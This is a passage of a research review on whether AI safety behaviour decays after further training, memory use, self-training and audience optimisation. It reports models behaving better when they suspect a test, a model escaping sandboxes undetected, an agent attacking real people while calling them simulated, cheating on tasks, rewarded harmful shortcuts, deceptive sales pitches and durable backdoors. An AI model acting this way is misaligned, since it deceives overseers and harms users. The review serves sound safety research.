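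Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the drop. Deleting the summaries should restore the full 99.4%, since that would recreate the original condition. A control using unrelated text of the same length would help rule out the possibility that a long technical prompt lowers refusals regardless of the strategies it contains.

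#### Shortcuts that had earned good ratings

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 case histories in which a shortcut had pleased users or earned good feedback. In one medical case, the agent had learned to reassure people and suggest deep breathing, and it gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. When leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were given these histories as memory, they chose the harmful shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average. The rate was 51.4% when they were also told to treat memories as references. Without any memory, no model chose the harmful shortcut.

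That zero is the closest these studies come to testing reversal, and it indicates that the problem was in the history. But the researchers had built the histories to reward bad conduct, so the pressure was reversed rather than removed.

In another simulation, a customer-service agent worked for 100 rounds and was tested on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its conduct was stable until round 60, then suddenly deteriorated. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The timing is uncertain because each test had only ten requests, but the agent appears to have adopted a rule from a single rewarded exception.

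#### Tools and workflows

The tool results are weaker evidence about decay. When agents created tools and reused them later, the outcome was unsafe in 65.5% of tests on average. When agents imported software containing hidden malicious code, even the most careful model refused only 7.3% of the time, or 69.0% when explicitly told to check for safety. The study did not compare these figures with the same models' earlier conduct, and missing a hidden flaw may reflect a lack of skill rather than a lost disposition.

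In a test of workflows, a program redesigned the steps that an agent used to write code, keeping changes that improved the agent's score on harmless problems. Over 20 rounds, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selected workflow produced three separate answers and combined them, and the combining step tended to favor more detailed answers.

That step could lower refusals even if each answer was as cautious as before. Suppose each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow refuses only if all three are refusals. If the attempts were independent, the workflow would refuse 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request tend to agree, so the match is partly coincidence. Adding an instruction to consider safety when combining the answers raised refusals only to 13.1%.

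### When use becomes training data

If a model is trained further on data from its use, starting a new session no longer removes the change. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves, including Absolute Zero, in which one model alternately invents coding problems and solves them. All the models tested became less safe, although their self-made data contained no explicitly harmful content. Two models tested every ten steps over 200 steps became less safe gradually. The pressure had been removed in this case, and the decline resembles the loss of safety after fine-tuning on harmless data. However, some of the starting models had only been pretrained, so they had little safety training to lose.

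Before self-training, an agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, it did neither in the researchers' examples. A short round of safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

#### Training to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the preferences of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people compared two messages and chose one. One method trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred, and a second also trained them to predict the audience's comments. Another model then checked the results for misconduct.

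| Messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen, winning messages | Qwen, with comments | Llama before | Llama, winning messages | Llama, with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
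| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter with the second method.

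El and Zou emphasize relative increases, which make small changes look large. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, but on a test set of 1,024 products that means a rise from about 9 pitches to 15, which could be chance. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much less likely to be chance. The abstract also pairs gains and harms from different models or methods. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deception, but deception rose by 5.7% in the version of Llama that made that gain.

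The experiment doesn't establish that deception spread because it won over the audience. Training on winning pitches barely changed Qwen's sales performance, which was 0.08 points above an even split with the original model, but it produced the largest relative rise in misrepresentation. Ordinary fine-tuning may have weakened the model's honesty regardless of what the audience preferred. A control trained on randomly chosen messages would separate the two effects. If misconduct rose as much in the control, the cause would be removed pressure, whereas a rise only in the models trained on winning messages would mean the audience was rewarding it.

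Real people also preferred the Llama model's new pitches, choosing them over the originals in 520 of 925 comparisons. This supports using the simulated audience as a guide to what sells, but the participants were not judging whether the pitches were true.

### When a test supplies the cue for good conduct

Any measurement of decay relies on tests, and a model may behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. If so, that cue would be missing in ordinary use, and the test could hide a large loss of cooperation.

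| Invented example | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which the model suspects a test | 20% | 96% |
| Good conduct when it suspects one | 95% | 95% |
| Good conduct when it does not | 80% | 50% |
| Good conduct that the tests record | 83% | 93% |

The model's conduct in ordinary use has become much worse, but its measured conduct has improved by ten points.

In tests before release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos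 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of its runs in one test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Monitoring also helps maintain pressure on a model during use. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 in simulated sandboxes, which are meant to limit what an agent can reach. In the least protected one, the model did not try to escape in 64% of runs. When it did try, it got out without triggering an alarm in 45% of attempts (about 16% of all runs), compared with less than 15% of attempts for earlier models. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning, and the version tested had its safeguards turned off.

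#### Does suspicion change conduct?

How often a model suspects a test doesn't show how much the test misleads, because the model can suspect it and still behave as it otherwise would. cheema (2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic examined the model's internal states and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. According to cheema, the report gives little or no indication of whether this made the model's conduct better or worse, or by how much.

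Some experiments find that models behave better when they see signs of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task whose flaws were accidental. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

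Researchers can also directly suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. This is evidence that suspicion had been improving its conduct, though the same features might help a model notice that a request is dishonest.

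Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six models they compared at OpenAI, using safety tests and comparable situations from real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially if the stated purpose was right and lowered them substantially if it was wrong. A model that wrongly guesses that a safety test measures persistence, for instance, may continue despite a warning that it would have respected in real use.

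A model can use the suspicion that a situation is simulated as an excuse for harm. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. But that belief can't explain all of its conduct, because it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

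#### Testing without the cue

Because these results conflict, evaluators cannot correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount for a model's suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

Alternatively, researchers can remove the signs of a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them, so that its input resembles what it would receive in use. To study decay, researchers could replay the same conversations with checkpoints from before and after further training, and count how often each checkpoint flags a conversation as a possible test. A fall in good conduct would be easier to interpret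 if both checkpoints did so equally often.

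## How the original training affects what lasts

Two models can behave equally well at the end of training, yet one can keep more of that behavior than the other after the same further training, possibly because they learned it differently. In animals, an unused trait can persist because it shares genes with traits that are still useful (buttressing pleiotropy). By analogy, a model's refusals should last longer if they rely on abilities that later training still rewards, such as explaining things or working out what a request is for, than if the model learned to refuse separately from such abilities.

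But sharing weights can also speed up the loss of a disposition, as shared genes may have sped up the loss of eyes in cavefish. The prediction therefore depends on whether the old disposition and the new task push the shared weights in the same direction.

### Fixed refusals and grounded answers

Many assistants tend to repeat nearly the same words when they refuse. When Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests, about half of its answers began "I cannot provide information". For harmless requests, the most common opening appeared in only about 1% of answers. The researchers suspected that such refusals have little connection with the model's other knowledge.

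Researchers trained a Llama model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or an explanation specific to the request. The model learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast, reproducing either one almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even for harmful requests it had not seen. It did not learn to reproduce the explanations word for word, which is expected because each one was different.

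At the start of training, they also measured each kind of answer's gradient norm, which is the overall size of its push on the weights.

| Answer the model has to learn | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 |
| Irrelevant fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 |
| Fixed explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 |
| Explanation grounded in the request | 1.23 | 7.3 |

These figures come from four requests and cover only the model's output layer. The norms follow the losses closely, so they mainly show that a grounded explanation is close to what the model would have written anyway. A strong initial push doesn't prove that later training can easily undo the result.

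#### What counts as retention

To test retention directly, the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues taught three pretrained models to handle harmful requests, then trained them on 10,000 harmless instructions. They tried fixed refusals, grounded answers, and the answers that each company's finished assistant normally gives. To get the grounded answers, they asked an assistant to analyze why a request was harmful. They usually had to weaken that assistant's tendency to refuse first, because it might otherwise have used stock phrases.

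| Harmful-response rate, before and after the harmless training | Fixed refusals | Assistant's usual answers | Grounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3%, 74.8% | 46.5%, 63.8% | 28.8%, 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9%, 86.5% | 18.3%, 73.2% | 10.5%, 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9%, 79.8% | 37.7%, 68.7% | 35.1%, 60.6% |

Each model learned from a different set of harmful requests, so the rows are not comparable. Within each row, grounded answers produced the lowest rate before and after. The Llama version trained on grounded answers refused a similar share of harmless requests that sounded dangerous as the version trained on fixed refusals, so it was not simply refusing more of everything.

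Whether the models also retained grounded answers better than fixed refusals depends on the measure. In Qwen, the harmful-response rate rose by 29.9 points in the version trained on grounded answers and by 25.6 points in the version trained on fixed refusals. But the grounded version started with more safe responses and kept a larger share of them, 58% compared with 50%.

Persistence here is the share of the advantage of grounded answers that survived the harmless training.

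| Advantage of grounded answers, in points, before and after | Qwen | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over fixed refusals | 20.4, 16.1 | 13.3, 16.4 | 6.8, 19.2 |
| Over the assistant's usual answers | 17.7, 5.0 | 7.8, 3.1 | 2.7, 8.1 |

The advantage over fixed refusals mostly survived in Qwen (a persistence of 0.79) and grew in the other two models, which supports the claim that fixed refusals are unusually fragile. Most of the advantage over ordinary assistant answers disappeared in Qwen and Mistral, so explaining the harm may add little durability beyond what varied wording already provides. Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that variety alone would add durability.

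In an experiment with preference optimization, two versions of a Mistral assistant started out nearly equal, each complying with fewer than 1% of harmful requests. One was trained on a standard set of preferred answers and the other on answers that Zhang and colleagues had selected for being natural, safe and helpful. After the harmless training, they complied with 75.4% and 71.3% of harmful requests, respectively. The selected answers helped slightly, but starting with near-perfect refusal did little to protect either version.

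#### Shared abilities or a smaller change?

Zhang and colleagues also measured perplexity, here meaning how unlikely a trained model's answers are under the original pretrained model. In each of the three settings, versions with lower perplexity tended to lose less safety, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. Across all settings combined, the correlation was only 0.28, and there was no clear further benefit below a perplexity of about 3.

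Two explanations fit this. Later training on ordinary instructions may keep reinforcing the abilities that grounded answers use, which is buttressing. Or a familiar answer may require only a small change to the weights, so later training has less to disturb. An experiment could distinguish these by following the same safety training with either explanatory text or a task that needs only one-word labels. If buttressing is the cause, grounded answers should have a larger advantage after the explanatory text. Zhang and colleagues continued training two Llama versions on school mathematics, and the grounded one still refused more often, but solving those problems also involves writing out explanations, so the result fits both accounts.

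### Learning something early

How long a model retains something can depend on when it learned it. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text, post-trained them on text about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some models had also seen part of the music data during pretraining. Post-training continued until performance on music stopped improving, and by then early exposure made almost no difference to that performance. But after the chemistry training, the models with more early exposure had kept more of what they had learned about music.

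Moving some of the music data into pretraining improved retention even when every model saw that data exactly once, although putting it all in post-training gave the best immediate performance. Early exposure also helped when the order of subjects changed, and when the models learned to follow instructions instead of learning about music. A developer who tested the models only at the end of post-training would have missed the difference in retention. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, though, and did not cover refusal or honesty.

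*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) similarly reports that replaying earlier data during later training is not a substitute for early exposure to a subject. Early exposure still helped at every level of replay the study tried.

#### A theory in which isolation protects

Feng and colleagues explain their result with a simplified two-layer linear network, in which each feature's strength is the product of two weights, *ab*. They sort features by which tasks use them.

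| Feature | Effect of the later fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All tasks need it at the same strength | It stays as it is |
| All tasks use it, but at different strengths | Fine-tuning overwrites it |
| Only the post-training task uses it | Fine-tuning leaves it alone |

The slope of the loss with respect to each factor of the product, *a* or *b*, is proportional to the other factor, so if both are zero, training can't change either. Post-training therefore can't create a feature that pretraining never started. Instead, it has to adjust features that other tasks also use, and later fine-tuning changes those back. A little early exposure makes *a* and *b* nonzero, which gives post-training a feature to build on.

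Real networks start with small random weights, which makes a new feature slow to grow. Suppose that *a* and *b* are equal, the target strength is 1, and training follows the slope of ½(1 − *ab*)². The time to reach half strength is then ½ ln((1 − *w*)/*w*), where *w* is the starting strength. This is about 4.6 units from a starting strength of 0.0001 and 1.1 units from 0.1. Early exposure could therefore give a specialized feature a large head start, even if that exposure is not strictly necessary.

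Under this theory, the prediction about shared foundations holds only if the tasks require the shared feature at the same strength, because training would then correct any drift. If they require different strengths, sharing makes the feature more likely to change, and a disposition would last longer if it had its own features. The formal result is also weaker than the experimental results, since it proves only that a model without early exposure forgets at least as much as one with it.

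### Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* studied how early exposure affects conduct. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text. For some of the models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible actions. In one question, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions.

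| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with favorable documents chose it 9% of the time. The gap between them had shrunk from 36 points to 25, a persistence of about 0.7. This estimate is rough because the prompts used before and after this training differed.

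This is useful evidence about removed pressure because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic or dangerous content, and not deception or power-seeking by the model itself. The model trained on favorable documents became slightly more misaligned during post-training while the ordinary model improved, so the first model's lead shrank but remained large. However, choosing between two written options is an easy test of conduct, and the study did not include reinforcement learning on mathematics or code.

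In one comparison, the content of the favorable documents mattered more than when the model saw them. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% when the documents had appeared throughout pretraining and 15.2% when the researchers had added about a tenth as many at the very end.

The models stayed aligned through harmless further training, but the documents did not protect them against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to bad behavior in many other areas. Whether a disposition lasts once the pressure is removed therefore does not reliably predict whether it will withstand training that rewards the opposite behavior.

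#### Values that outlasted refusals

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from starting early. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, each applying a written constitution to the passage before it. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model with the comments throughout pretraining and another with the same comments only in the final stage. Both then received the same post-training.

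The model with early comments followed the constitution more closely and made better choices in moral dilemmas that its training had not covered. The model with late comments did no better on the dilemmas than a model without comments, but its refusals withstood jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) at least as well as those of the model with early comments.

The researchers then trained all the models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model followed the constitution less well and made worse choices in the dilemmas, but those with early comments still did better than the others. The models' refusals weakened much more. On one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. Replaying 3,000 safety examples during the chemistry training prevented most of both kinds of damage.

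Minder and colleagues conclude that values are more deeply embedded than refusals, but they measured the two differently, which makes this less certain. They measured values by which of two options the model assigned a higher probability, and that choice can stay the same even when the probabilities shift a great deal. For most jailbreak tests, they counted a success if any of five answers complied. If the five were independent, a success rate of 20% to 60% would correspond to only about 4% to 17% of individual answers complying. Values may therefore look more durable than refusals even when a preference survives by a small margin and refusals fail only occasionally.

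A different test gives somewhat better support. Changing the marker that introduces the assistant's turn broke refusals in every model but hardly affected the measured values. Because the weights did not change, this resembles plastic loss.

Later training also had to connect the early learning with the assistant. The advantage on moral dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers expressed the same values in the same style as the comments. In another experiment, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Averaged over five articles, the model with early comments still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after the full training, while an ordinary model never cited it.

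#### Earliest is not always best

The two pretraining studies reached different conclusions about whether favorable text can be left until the end. They used different tests, and one used documents about AI systems while the other used comments in the assistant's own voice. Scale may also matter. When Minder and colleagues moved from a smaller model and 100 billion tokens to a larger model and 500 billion, the early model's advantage over the late one on dilemmas grew from about 4 points to 19.

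Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the starting point more finely. They introduced safety material at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of the text, or not at all, and used only safe text until then. The material included refusals and harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger. The models later received ordinary safety training and one pass of training on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

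After the mathematics training, models that generated answers in the usual way were safest if the safety material had been introduced about 20% of the way through their original training. Models that had it from the beginning saw more of it but were not safer. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need some general knowledge of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. Starting at the beginning was best when the software also checked drafts for a warning tag that the model had learned to attach to harmful text.

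### Sharing a subject is not enough

If a shared basis protects unused behaviors, training on some rules from a set might preserve the others. Baines and colleagues tested a similar idea with an invented version of Python. They trained models on documents describing eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, then fine-tuned them on programs that used only four of the rules.

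At every model size, the models used those four rules more often as fine-tuning went on and the other four less often, even though all eight belonged to the same language. Fine-tuning may even have discouraged the unused rules, if the example programs included places where one of them could have applied but was not used.

The result was more favorable for the same study's charter for dispatching ships. Fine-tuning covered five of its seven clauses. One model trained on documents about the charter followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% without those documents. For another model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Much of the gain depended on documents that showed dispatchers following those two clauses, and it shrank when the researchers replaced these documents with general descriptions of the same length.

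The amount of early text also poorly predicted how well its effects lasted. The charter documents totaled 190 million tokens, yet a handful of conflicting fine-tuning examples reversed most of their effect. Feng and colleagues' theory may explain why. The conflicting examples involved the same decision as the charter, choosing a ship, but rewarded a different answer, so they acted directly on whatever the two motives shared.

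### Training many good traits together

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* gives the best evidence that good conduct in different areas shares a basis. OpenAI's researchers wrote realistic conversations that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as health and law. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning (RL) with these conversations and rewarded good conduct in them. A control model received the same amount of ordinary RL.

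The model trained with the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests of conduct. In a narrower version, all the new conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, it scored 0.40 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, compared with 0.14 for the control. The rewards mattered more than the topic of the conversations. When the researchers used the conversations from many fields but rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the main tests.

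Different alignment traits seem to have only a partly shared basis. Across released OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.11. A single factor explained 28% of the variation in scores, somewhat more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance. A model that does well on one test is therefore only slightly more likely than average to do well on another.

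#### What harmful fine-tuning did

To test persistence, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Test | Control without RL | Model with beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional health questions | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
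| Following OpenAI's rules for model behavior | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got much worse at giving medical advice, as intended, but the damage spread much less to other areas in the model with beneficial-trait RL. On the three general tests, its scores fell by an average of 0.26 points less than the control's.

These results cannot show that the good traits caused the difference, because the control had received no RL, unlike the control in the earlier comparisons. The paper acknowledges that a large amount of RL of any kind might make behavior harder to change. The researchers also did not run the same fine-tuning on a model trained on just one trait, so the benefit of training many traits together is untested. Finally, the fine-tuning rewarded bad advice, so it reversed the original pressure rather than only removing it.

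A test with harmful prompts had a better control, though it measured how prompts affect the model's behavior, not the effect of changing its weights. When the models were told to act as a careless medical adviser, the ordinary RL model's average score fell by 0.25, compared with 0.12 for the model with beneficial-trait RL. A prompt asking for careful advice raised both models' scores by about 0.09. Beneficial-trait RL therefore made the model harder to push toward bad conduct without making it less responsive to good instructions.

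A shared basis may have helped good conduct learned in health conversations reach coding, but it may also explain why bad medical advice damaged the control's conduct in general. If conduct in different fields does share a basis, rewarding good conduct in one field should preserve it in others after the rewards there stop. Researchers could test this by training two models on all 12 fields, then continuing to reward good conduct in health for the first model and stopping all such rewards for the second. If honesty in law and engineering lasted longer in the first model, that would be the clearest case of buttressing in a network so far.

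### Bad dispositions can last too

These mechanisms apply to bad conduct as well as good. In the dispatching experiment, profit-seeking was more durable than charter-following. Models that had read documents favoring profit chose profit 92% of the time after neutral fine-tuning. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favored the charter, the rate fell to 46%, a much smaller drop than charter-following showed when 2% of the examples opposed it.

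Training on bad examples does not always do lasting harm. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining was less aligned than the ordinary model before post-training but better aligned afterward. The researchers suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad conduct may be easier to train away from it. But when they introduced the bad examples later, some of the harm persisted through post-training.

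Emergent misalignment is often easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that light fine-tuning could correct it, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' later results. The paper cautions that other kinds of misalignment may not be as easy to correct. A version of GPT-4o trained only to be helpful sometimes recommended suicide without being asked, and fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made it do so more often. Ordinary training can therefore strengthen an existing fault without rewarding it.

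*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that apparently minor features of the training data affected whether misalignment seemed permanent. When the researchers evened out those features without changing the text's meaning, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. Researchers who test whether a disposition can be reversed could therefore mistake differences in data format for differences in how deeply a model holds it.

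#### Hidden, or gone?

A model may also stop showing a fault in tests while remaining capable of it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. Similarly, a good disposition can go unexpressed because its cues are missing. Restoring the cues would help reveal either one, but a developer has to know what they are.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, deliberately tried to confine bad behavior in this way. They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents saying that unsafe behavior belongs only in situations marked by that word. They then trained it to give risky advice with the word in the prompt and tested it without the word.

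| Misaligned answers without the marker | Risky advice | Other misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Control without the documents | 49% | 41% |
| Model that had read the documents | 21% | 17% |

The early documents changed how far the effects of later bad training spread, which the favorable text in *Alignment Pretraining* did not do. But similar wording in a prompt could bring the misconduct back even without the marker, and the method did not work reliably in a smaller and a larger model of the same family. Inoculation prompting, which asked for harmful advice during the bad training, reduced risky advice more than the early documents did and reduced other misconduct by about the same amount.

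Hidden faults may be especially durable. In Feng and colleagues' theory, the isolation that protects a good disposition from unrelated fine-tuning would equally protect a backdoor from safety training.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* suggests that reinforcement learning (RL) may entrench good personas, meaning consistent patterns of character. If RL in general has this effect, it could also entrench cheating that a model learned from faulty scoring. Researchers could test this by training two models to cheat equally often, one with RL and the other with supervised fine-tuning, and comparing how much corrective training each needs.
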